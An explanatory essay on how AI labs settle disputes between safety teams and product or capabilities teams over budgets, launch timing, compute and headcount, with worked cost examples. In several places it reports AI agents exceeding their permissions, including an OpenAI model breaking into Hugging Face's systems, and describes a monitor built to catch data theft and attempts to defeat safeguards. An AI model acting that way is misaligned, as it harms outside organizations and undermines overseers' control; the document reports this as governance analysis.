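# How AI Labs Handle Conflicts Between Safety Teams and Product or Capabilities Teams

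## Who disagrees, about what, and who decides

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, employ people to keep those models from doing harm, people to make them more capable, and people to sell them. These groups share money and chips, and they regularly disagree about how to use those resources, how long to test a model before release, and what the model may say to customers.

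A safety team's main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from a lab's models. Its members include alignment researchers, who study how to make models act as intended, and people who write usage policy. A typical task is testing whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A product team turns models into services and is responsible for users, revenue and release dates. For example, it might choose which week paying subscribers get a voice feature. A capabilities team trains models to be more capable, for instance by having a model attempt thousands of programming problems and rewarding the solutions that work.

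The division between safety and product teams is not always clear. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, studied 79 responsible AI job postings from across industry and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They found seven occupations, from researchers and engineers to policy analysts, and the managers among them worked directly on product development. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

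People outside safety teams worry about safety too. OpenAI has cited its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence. Some of the worst quarrels aren't about safety. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, recalled a "fierce conflict" with a fellow research leader over compute, the processing capacity of AI chips.

### Who has the last word

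As a rough rule, a research head decides what to train and which experiments get compute, and a product head decides on features. The chief executive decides whether to launch a major model and settles whatever the two heads cannot agree on. If there is a board committee, it mostly reviews what the executives have done.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, sets out who decides on risky launches. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster" a launch, because leadership can decide without its recommendation. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board's Safety and Security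 Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

In a 2015 email to Elon Musk that OpenAI later published, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. This is stricter than giving the board only the power to reverse a release decision, because a model would stay unreleased if the board did nothing.

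These arrangements may change soon. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Many disputes never reach a written procedure. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, oversaw the research and technical teams and often stood between them and the commercial teams, according to *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). She sometimes delayed a model, over commercial objections, because safety staff wanted more time. But when Altman pushed for a quick release of the reasoning model o1, many of the teams under Murati objected and lost, one source told the reporters. OpenAI disputed many of the article's characterizations,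 and two members of the board's safety committee said the company had delivered o1 safely.

### Why they clash even when all of them care

Suppose that everyone in the building sincerely wants a safe model. They would still fight, and a little arithmetic shows why.

A hypothetical lab plans to launch a shopping agent, a model that can spend its users' money. The safety team asks to delay the launch by 20 days to test whether a fraudulent web page can trick the agent into sending payments. The delay would cost $400,000 a day in lost sales, or $8 million in total. The safety team thinks there is a 5% chance that the test will catch a serious flaw, which would otherwise cause $400 million in losses. The company would bear $100 million of that in refunds and lost business. By the team's estimate, the test would prevent an average of $20 million in total losses, well above the cost of the delay.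 But it would save the company only $5 million on average, so a company that counts only its own losses should launch without the test.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for human-level AI, made this point more generally when he left in 2024. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert, and fresh claims*, quotes him on "a misalignment between private and societal interests", which regulation can help reduce. Brundage added that labs struggle to make credible safety commitments or verify one another's, which encourages them to cut corners.

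The 5% is also by far the least certain number in the calculation. The $8 million comes from a sales forecast, but nobody can look up the chance of a flaw. If the product head thinks it is 1%, the test saves only $4 million on average and isn't worth its cost on either count. Experience settles the disagreement slowly because, even on the safety team's own estimate, 19 out of 20 such tests find nothing and will look like three wasted weeks. When a test does find a flaw, engineers fix it and the fraud never happens, so there is no loss to point to.

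Competition gives a lab more to lose by delaying a release. If a rival's agent is due on June 10, the lab may lose customers for good, and the product head can add that the public gains little from a delay if people simply use the rival's less careful product. OpenAI's framework includes a version of this reasoning. It allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI introduced the clause alongside changes that divided AI safety and security experts, Fortune (2025) reported. I think most managers would call the clause a reasonable answer to a real problem, but it also means that a rival's conduct can weaken a safety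 team's case even if the model under test hasn't changed.

The groups also know different things, because safety staff spend their days with the model's worst outputs and product staff spend theirs with customers who want it sooner. Even when they see the same evidence, they can draw different conclusions. In *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), Karen Hao, a journalist who interviewed OpenAI employees, described how two factions interpreted the success of ChatGPT. The commercial side saw proof of demand and wanted more products. The side that feared AI saw 100 million people using a tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that the company should slow down. Steven Levy of Wired, in a passage quoted in The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup*, made a serious argument for the commercial view, which is that products bring in money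 and also teach a lab how to control its models. The weakness of this argument is that the lab learns from harm that has already reached users.

Finally, the groups are accountable for results over different periods. A product manager may have to explain this quarter's revenue, and a capabilities researcher the results of the current training run. A safety researcher may be working on a failure that would appear two models from now, if at all. Rismani and Moon list misaligned incentives among the difficulties found in earlier studies of responsible-AI staff. Those studies looked well beyond frontier labs and were done before ChatGPT and the current AI race.

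### What gives a team bargaining power

Bargaining power often decides disputes that good intentions don't settle. It is the extent to which a team can get its way, given what each side loses if they fail to agree. It has five main sources, and each would change the outcome in the shopping agent example, where the safety team still wants 20 days and the figures are invented.

| Source of power | What is different | Extra days of testing |
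| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The product head makes a courtesy offer | 2 |
| Formal authority | No launch without the safety lead's signature | 20 |
| Knowledge others need | Only safety staff can build the fraud filter that the payment company demands | 10 |
| Threat to leave | Two safety engineers whom the lab needs for its next model have offers from a rival | 7 |
| Outside attention | A newspaper reports that a competitor's agent emptied a customer's account | 15 |
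| Legal duties | The law holds the lab to its published test procedure, which includes a 12-day fraud test | 12 |

Formal authority is the strongest of these because it changes what happens when talks fail. Without a signature, the agent doesn't launch, and the product head loses $400,000 for every day the argument continues. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such signature to withhold, so its members have to persuade the people who decide.

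Safety teams do have leverage through their expertise. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, so a product team with a deadline needs colleagues who can build those safeguards and show that they work. Safety teams lose this leverage once others can do the same work.

Threatening to quit works for the employees who would be missed most, who may not be the safety team. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, hundreds of employees threatened to quit unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and he was back within days. Safety staff have had less success by leaving. Kahn and colleagues reported that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned in the six months to October 2024. Some of those who stayed hoped for fewer conflicts after the departure of colleagues they considered too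 reluctant to release anything.

The effect of outside attention is harder to measure. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A pause like that is a large sacrifice for a capabilities team. TechSpot noted that it came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. OpenAI instead cited the Hugging Face attack and the "critical" cybersecurity abilities of an upcoming model. Either reason could have been enough on its own, so the timing doesn't show whether Sanders's threat influenced the decision.

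Legal duties involve the company's lawyers in these disputes, often on the safety team's side. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet a California law on frontier AI and a European code of practice, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. It must also document why it considers the risk acceptable. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes. But OpenAI refers back to the older framework for the details of who decides on a deployment, which leaves the decision with the chief executive. A legal duty can also limit what a safety team gets. In the invented case, the procedure calls for 12 days, so the lawyers have no reason to ask for 20.

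### How the factions formed

The split at OpenAI is almost as old as its business. The founders set up a nonprofit in 2015 to keep AI development free of the profit motive, found that they needed far more money for compute than donations would bring, and placed a profit-making company under the nonprofit. From then on, Hao told Hendrix, some people joined because they were excited about building products and others because they trusted the nonprofit to halt development if necessary. Altman reportedly called these factions "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff. The factions are well attested, though the wording of the email is secondhand.

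According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, had one top safety demand during the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment: a "merge and assist" clause. Under the clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that came closer to safely building human-level AI, and would give that rival its resources.

According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei, by then vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, vice president of safety and policy, left OpenAI in 2020. They founded Anthropic with other former colleagues in January 2021. They seem to have tried to win the argument inside OpenAI first. Willison (2023) quotes a New York Times report, based on three people, that the scientist who went on to form Anthropic and other researchers had asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and left after failing. The Times dates the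 departure to 2021 rather than 2020.

Disagreements at OpenAI became more consequential after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. By the following November, Time credited Altman with having "kicked off a global race" in AI. Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of new employees joined OpenAI, many from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier recruits had come from research or safety. The company grew from fewer than 800 people to almost 1,800 in the ten months or so after Altman's dismissal and return. Hao and a colleague at The Atlantic saw the dismissal as the climax of the fight between the factions. But it was at least partly about trust between Altman and the board, which accused him of a lack of candor. A law firm that later investigated found that this trust had broken down.

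### The decisions they fight over

The public record of such disputes is fullest for OpenAI and Meta. The same decisions come up again and again, roughly in this order over a model's life:

1. How much money safety work gets, and whether the company treats it as an expense or as part of the product's value.
2. How to divide compute and staff. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute to a safety team is the best-known case.
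3. Which research to pursue when a method makes a model more capable but harder to oversee.
4. When to launch, and how much testing to finish first.
5. Whether to relax the content policy, the rules on what a model may say or help with.
6. Whether to ship a change that makes people use the product more when it may not be good for them.

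## Arguing for a safety budget: expense or product value

Most large companies set their budgets once a year. The finance department gives each unit a provisional spending limit, the unit's head asks for more, and the chief executive and finance chief decide between the requests. Partway through the year, they compare spending with the plan and make cuts if sales are lower than expected.

The head of a product team can use revenue to justify a budget request, for example by promising that $10 million of new staff will bring in $30 million. A safety team is usually a cost center, meaning that the company records its spending as an expense and credits it with no revenue, so its head can promise only that something bad will become less likely.

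A safety team treated as a cost center is an easy target when money is short. Cutting $10 million from a sales team loses the company customers within months. Cutting the same amount from a safety team raises this year's profit by the full $10 million, and any harm will come later, possibly after the manager who made the cut has moved on.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI fairness, privacy, transparency and safety in companies. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff often had to fit their tests into schedules and budgets that model developers or product teams had set, so the tests were shallow. Leaders tended to resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

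### Putting a price on an accident

The usual way to defend a cost center is to estimate the losses it prevents. Suppose a lab is considering a $50 million safety program for next year. The program is meant to stop the lab's AI agents from breaking into a bank, which would cost the lab $2 billion in compensation and lost business. The safety team estimates the yearly chance of this at 5% without the program and 2% with it. The expected loss (the chance multiplied by the cost) falls from $100 million to $40 million. The program saves $60 million on average and costs $50 million, so it is worth funding.

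The finance chief thinks the starting chance is 3%. The expected loss would then fall only from $60 million to $40 million, so the lab would be paying $50 million to save $20 million. The program breaks even if the starting chance is 4.5%. The two of them disagree only about that chance, which, as with the flaw in the shopping agent, is the one number nobody can look up.

The lab would also be slow to learn from experience which estimate is right. A lab with a 5% yearly risk of an incident has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a lab with a 3% risk has about a 74% chance. Ten years without an incident would be only slight evidence for the finance chief's number, and by then the lab would have replaced its models many times.

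Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. Suppose the lab logs 40 attempts a year by agents to exceed their permissions, and engineers think one in a thousand such attempts would get into a bank's systems. The chance of that happening in a given year is then about 4%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is still a guess, but engineers can debate it by examining real attempts and revise it when an agent gets further than they expected.

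A finance chief may also ask what each part of the program achieves. For example, the first $20 million, spent on tighter access controls, might cut the chance from 5% to 3%, and the other $30 million might cut it from 3% to 2%. The first part saves $40 million and the second saves $20 million, so by the safety team's own numbers, the lab should approve the first $20 million and refuse the rest. A safety lead who requests the whole package because its total savings exceed its total cost should be ready to answer this objection.

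Real incidents give some idea of the size of the loss, the other number in the calculation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute OpenAI used to investigate had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is far less than $2 billion, and a skeptical finance chief could cite it. But the estimate covers only the investigation. OpenAI said the security work that followed came at "great cost" but gave no total, and the agents could have broken into something more important.

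### The case that safety is part of the product

A safety lead can avoid much of this dispute by arguing that safety work makes the product better and that the company should count it as an investment in sales. The best historical example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for giving the kind they preferred. Alignment researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 to teach machines goals that are hard to write down.

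OpenAI later applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3, a language model that often failed to do what users asked, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The additional training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022.

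A line of research that looked like pure expense in 2017 had become central to the company's main product five years later. But this is only one case, which people remember because it succeeded, and it concerned a flaw that every user could see.

Reliability is part of what customers pay for. A retailer whose AI agent handles refunds loses money each time the agent invents a policy, so it has reason to pay more for an agent that doesn't. The safety team can test how often this happens, and the sales staff can include the result in their pitch to the retailer.

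Fines and lawsuits make preventing failures more valuable. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global annual revenue, and Meta has had to defend lawsuits over harm to young users. In the invented lab, a likely fine of $500 million would raise the cost of the incident to $2.5 billion. The program would then save $75 million on the safety team's estimate and $25 million on the finance chief's. The fine strengthens the case for the program by raising both estimates by a quarter, but the disagreement over the starting chance of an incident matters much more, since it still makes the safety team's estimate three times the finance chief's.

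### Whether customers choose suppliers on safety

If safety is part of a product's value, customers should prefer safer suppliers. There is some evidence from 2025 and 2026 that business customers care about particular safeguards, but very little that they choose a lab for its overall safety.

The clearest support for treating safety as product value concerns data. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argued that a supplier's terms for keeping customer data can matter more to corporate buyers than a model's benchmark scores. Two studies from 2024 and 2025, reviewed by Deng and colleagues, found that work on explaining a model's decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it.

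Both protect the customer. They can conflict with protections for everyone else, because a safety team may want to keep conversation records to investigate misuse, while a buyer may be paying the supplier to delete them.

Spending figures offer weaker support for the argument that safety has product value. In *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, Chang (2026) reported in August, the month after the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in business spending. The finding came from an analysis of more than 70,000 US companies by Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bill payments. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) described an August survey of 162 businesses, in which 53 named OpenAI as their main platform for building agents, 39 named Google, and 18 named Anthropic, which has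 made safety a large part of its public identity.

Nothing here suggests that buyers were punishing OpenAI for the break-in, but a month is a short time for a company that has to renegotiate contracts and rebuild software before it can switch. Purchases also don't show buyers' motives, and a buyer may choose OpenAI for its price or because its staff already know the tools. Buyers concerned about safety had no obviously safer alternative. eWeek noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached the systems of real organizations during tests.

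Customers notice price immediately. Fortune (2026) reported in September that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. A safety lead who promises that customers will pay extra for safer models should therefore name those customers. "Three banks have refused to sign until we can show them this test" is a stronger claim than "the market values trust", and a product head can check it with a few phone calls.

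### Which arguments win support, and for what

The review by Deng and colleagues collects four arguments that staff across the industry have found useful with their teams and leaders. Each fits a budget request differently.

| Argument | How a safety lead might use it in a budget request | Where it is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work will take less effort | "This tool runs inside your existing release tests and adds an hour" | Some work can't be made cheap |
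| It pays in the long run through trust and reputation | "A scandal would cost us more than this team does" | Depends on a guess about the future |
| Customers are asking for it | "This contract requires it" | Covers only what customers can see |
| The law requires it, or soon will | "We can't sell in Europe without these records" | May produce paperwork and little else |

The legal argument works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments, according to the review, and a law sometimes influences budgets before it takes effect. The customer argument differs from the reputation argument because a current sale depends on the safety work, whereas a better reputation might bring in money only after several years.

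These findings come mostly from staff interviews, which 106 of the 161 studies used. Only two used controlled experiments, so the review can't show how much money any argument brings in. Most of the studies also covered older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places where researchers still need to do this work. A frontier lab may well respond differently, especially if many of its leaders joined because they feared what AI could do.

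The studies also show a drawback of relying on the business case. A 2024 study described companies that adopted ethical practices only where those practices agreed with business incentives. In many other studies, staff said that arguments based on profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Some organizations had adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations.

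For a frontier lab this is a serious problem, because no customer pays it to prevent the worst accidents it could cause. A company that buys a coding assistant notices no benefit when the lab tests whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the test prevents an attack, the people saved will never know, and most of them aren't the lab's customers.

The gap between the company's losses and the public's is even wider for catastrophes than for the shopping agent, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Imagine a lab worth $100 billion with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The public's expected loss is $500 million a year, but the shareholders' is at most $100 million. A program that removed the risk for $150 million a year would be well worth its price to the public, but it would cost the shareholders more than it saved them.

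A safety team that wins its budget by pointing to sales can grow while its work on catastrophes shrinks. For example, the team might get $10 million more for filters that stop a chatbot from insulting customers, and staff that work partly by moving two researchers who studied whether models deceive their overseers. The company could then truthfully say that its safety spending had gone up. One defense is to list work that has no customer separately in the budget, so that anyone who wants to cut it has to do so openly. The safety lead then has to justify that line as an expense, citing the losses it could prevent for the public as well as the company.

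Companies often find money for safety work only after something has gone wrong. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people in the field for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* and found that decision-making structures commonly reacted only to outside pressure. The timing of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources toward safety in August 2026, after the incident. A safety lead can prepare by keeping a costed list of projects rejected in the last budget round, since the weeks after an incident may be the best chance to fund them.

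### A published price: OpenAI's monitoring system

Labs rarely disclose the resources a particular safeguard requires. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute needed for a new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output rather than adjusting its parameters. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before training can reward the attempt.

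The system works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. If they detect something suspicious, automated investigators that cost more to run examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. When a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

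The 20% applies only to the work that the system covers, not to everything OpenAI spends on chips. In August, the system covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol used tools. It also covered all tool use by Astra, the upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI did not disclose what fraction of its inference this work made up, and it said the overhead varied substantially between workloads.

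The cost of monitoring depends heavily on how much inference it covers. A hypothetical lab spends $1 billion a year on compute, including $200 million on inference for its riskiest work. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of that inference, the lab pays $40 million for it, or 4% of its compute spending. Extending the same system to $500 million of inference would raise the cost to $100 million.

By November, OpenAI had widened its monitoring to most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The August percentage may not apply to all these uses, since a short chat presumably needs less investigation than an agent that runs code for hours.

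The 20% figure also covers only compute, so a manager who treats it as the full cost of safe training will ask for too little. OpenAI separately mentioned delays to frontier research, including a two-week training pause, and substantial engineering work to isolate its research systems, but it didn't estimate the cost of either. Staff also have to respond to alerts at night and investigate false alarms.

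Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead. A spokesperson said the company would not pass on the cost "directly", which leaves room for higher prices later. For now OpenAI pays for the monitoring out of its own margins, so the monitoring is an expense with no revenue credited to it, like a cost center. It does have a business purpose, because another break-in would be expensive, but no customer has to agree to pay for it.

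Chips spent on monitoring may also be worth more than they cost. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because it was short of compute. If customers would have paid the invented lab $80 million for the use of its $40 million of monitoring compute, its product head will say that monitoring costs $80 million. The safety lead can reply that chips reserved for research would not all have gone to customers, but the product head has a point when the lab is turning buyers away.

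How OpenAI introduced the system may matter as much to its survival as what it costs. Monitoring is required for the work it covers, so its cost rises and falls with the amount of training, and a capabilities team that wants a bigger run must find the compute to monitor it. The safety team doesn't have to argue for that money again each year. Deng and colleagues similarly found that safety work lasts longer as part of normal development than as a separate activity, which companies easily drop when time or money is short. But funding safety this way suits only safeguards tied to a particular run. Researchers who study how future models might fail have no run whose budget can cover their work, so they still have to ask for money each year.

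## Dividing compute and headcount

A safety team can have money in its budget and still be short of chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, a document companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips. Its stock of chips is therefore almost fixed in any given month, and one team can have more only if another has less.

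Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning it can move chips between research, model development, customers and internal use. It also says demand has historically exceeded capacity, so there is usually no spare compute.

### How teams get chips

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes the best-documented procedure, which OpenAI used in 2023 and 2024. The company reassessed teams' compute budgets every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, and senior managers granted or refused the request.

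Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips. For the coming quarter, it assigns 45,000 to customers, 45,000 to the capabilities team and 5,000 to the safety team, and keeps 5,000 for extra requests. Then three requests arrive in one week. The product team needs 3,000 chips to stop a new video feature from crashing, and expects to pay $2 million in refunds for each week without them. The capabilities team needs 2,000 to finish a training run on schedule, and the run already uses 30,000 other chips. The safety team wants 2,000 for six weeks to test whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

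Delaying the safety study by a week does no measurable harm, so the research head gives the spare chips to the other two teams. The same thing happens the next month with a different product. Each refusal is sensible on its own, but by the end of the year the study still hasn't started.

A safety lead can improve the odds of getting compute by giving the research a deadline. If the lab is nine months from training a model whose work its staff won't be able to check, the research has to finish before then. The lab can also let other teams borrow the safety team's chips on the condition that they later return more chip time than they used. A capabilities team that borrows 2,000 chips for six weeks might have to give the safety team 2,400 for six weeks in the next quarter. This discourages borrowing for small emergencies.

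### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI tried to settle in advance how much compute alignment research would get. It announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" and would spend that compute "over the next four years" on superintelligence alignment. It described the new team as its main research bet and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

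Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share had been 1% to 2%.

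The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a less capable model supervised a more capable one. But one source said the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time before reaching "a breaking point". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

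Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortages began. Five said they got worse after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never came back to work, and the five said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. If they are right, the team's compute depended heavily on his standing. Another source said the shortages had been there from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have turned the pledge into a budget.

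It is also possible that OpenAI's leaders didn't think the research was worth that much compute. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike with a plan that, in Kahn's summary, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical approaches to future ones. A leader with that view could refuse the team's requests without caring less about safety. But OpenAI had made the promise publicly, and a leader who changes their mind about it ought to say so.

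### What 20% could have meant

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The wording allows several readings, which imply very different amounts of compute because labs' compute grows so fast.

If the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total compute then doubled every year, the total would be 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. These figures are invented to illustrate how far apart the readings are.

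| Reading of the pledge | Units for safety in each of the four years | Share of each year's compute | Total units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 1.75% | 20 |
| A fifth of the original chips, reserved for four years | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 80 |
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 20% throughout | 300 |

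Many people understood the commitment in the last of these ways. When US senators wrote to OpenAI in 2024, they asked whether it would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research. On these numbers, that would provide 15 times as much compute as 20 units spread over four years.

The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is below the 2.5% to 5% that the team would have received during its ten months if OpenAI had spread the compute evenly over four years. The shortfall doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because a company that plans to spend most of the compute in the fourth year can give very little in the first. If the promise covered the four years as a whole, nobody could show a breach before July 2027, three years after the team was disbanded.

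OpenAI loosened the promise further in its reply to the senators. It said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period", and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, a much narrower subject than AI safety. Under the new wording, compute used to filter insulting chatbot replies could count toward the 20%.

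A safety lead who is offered a similar promise should ask for a share of each quarter's total compute rather than of the compute the lab has today. The lead should also settle what work counts toward that share, who measures it, and what happens if the team gets less than promised. For example, a lab could promise 8% of all chip-hours each quarter to a named list of projects, with any shortfall added to the next quarter. Eight percent is less than 20%, but the team would know within three months if the lab had fallen short.

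### Posts, departures and counts

Labs usually set headcount in the yearly budget, and a team lead who asks for six new researchers may get four. When someone leaves, the lab can let the team hire a replacement or give the post to another team, so a safety team can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it.

The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, and that only about 16 were left. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, was among those who had gone. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and described them as people "individually giving up".

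Meanwhile, OpenAI's total staff more than doubled in the roughly ten months after Altman's dismissal. If all 30 researchers Kokotajlo counted were there at the start, their share of the staff fell from about 4% to less than 1%.

Kokotajlo gave this count four months after leaving OpenAI, and it covers only people who worked on long-term risks. Others at the company worked on the safety of its existing models. Some members of the Superalignment team had moved to other groups where they could continue similar projects, so counting only the people on teams with "safety" in their name would miss them. In its reply to Goldman, OpenAI defended its safety record but did not give its own count.

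Counting safety staff has since become harder. OpenAI reorganized its Preparedness team in 2026, and determining whether more or fewer people now work on catastrophic risks would require a list of people and projects. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing three measurements of its AI development, none of which is a staff count.

### The share Anthropic has disclosed

One of those measurements is the share of research compute that goes to safety. Anthropic estimated it at about 6% for the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

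The 6% is a share of research and development compute, so safety's share of Anthropic's total compute is smaller. If research and development took 70% of the total, safety would get about 4%. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $430 million a week. Even 4% of that would be about $17 million a week.

Whether 6% is too little depends on what safety researchers could do with more. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic said safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't directly measure the effort put into safety. Gan cites a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Those budgets cover staff as well as compute,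 so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 6%.

A single week is also a small sample. If the safety team uses 6,000 of 100,000 research chips and the capabilities team starts using another 50,000 for a big training run, safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, even though the safety team uses as many chips as before. Gan adds that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels to sort the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor figures like this one.

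### What counts as safety, and whether the teams could use more

The lab with 100,000 chips might use 4,000 to study how models deceive people, 4,000 to run filters that block misuse, 3,000 to test models before release, and 9,000 to train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Its safety share is 4% if only the deception studies count and 20% if everything does. An executive can quote the 20% figure at a press conference while using the 4% figure to calculate next year's budget. The choice of what to count can matter a lot in practice. Counting OpenAI's monitoring system, which Constantin reported has a 20% overhead, would raise the company's safety share without giving researchers any more chips.

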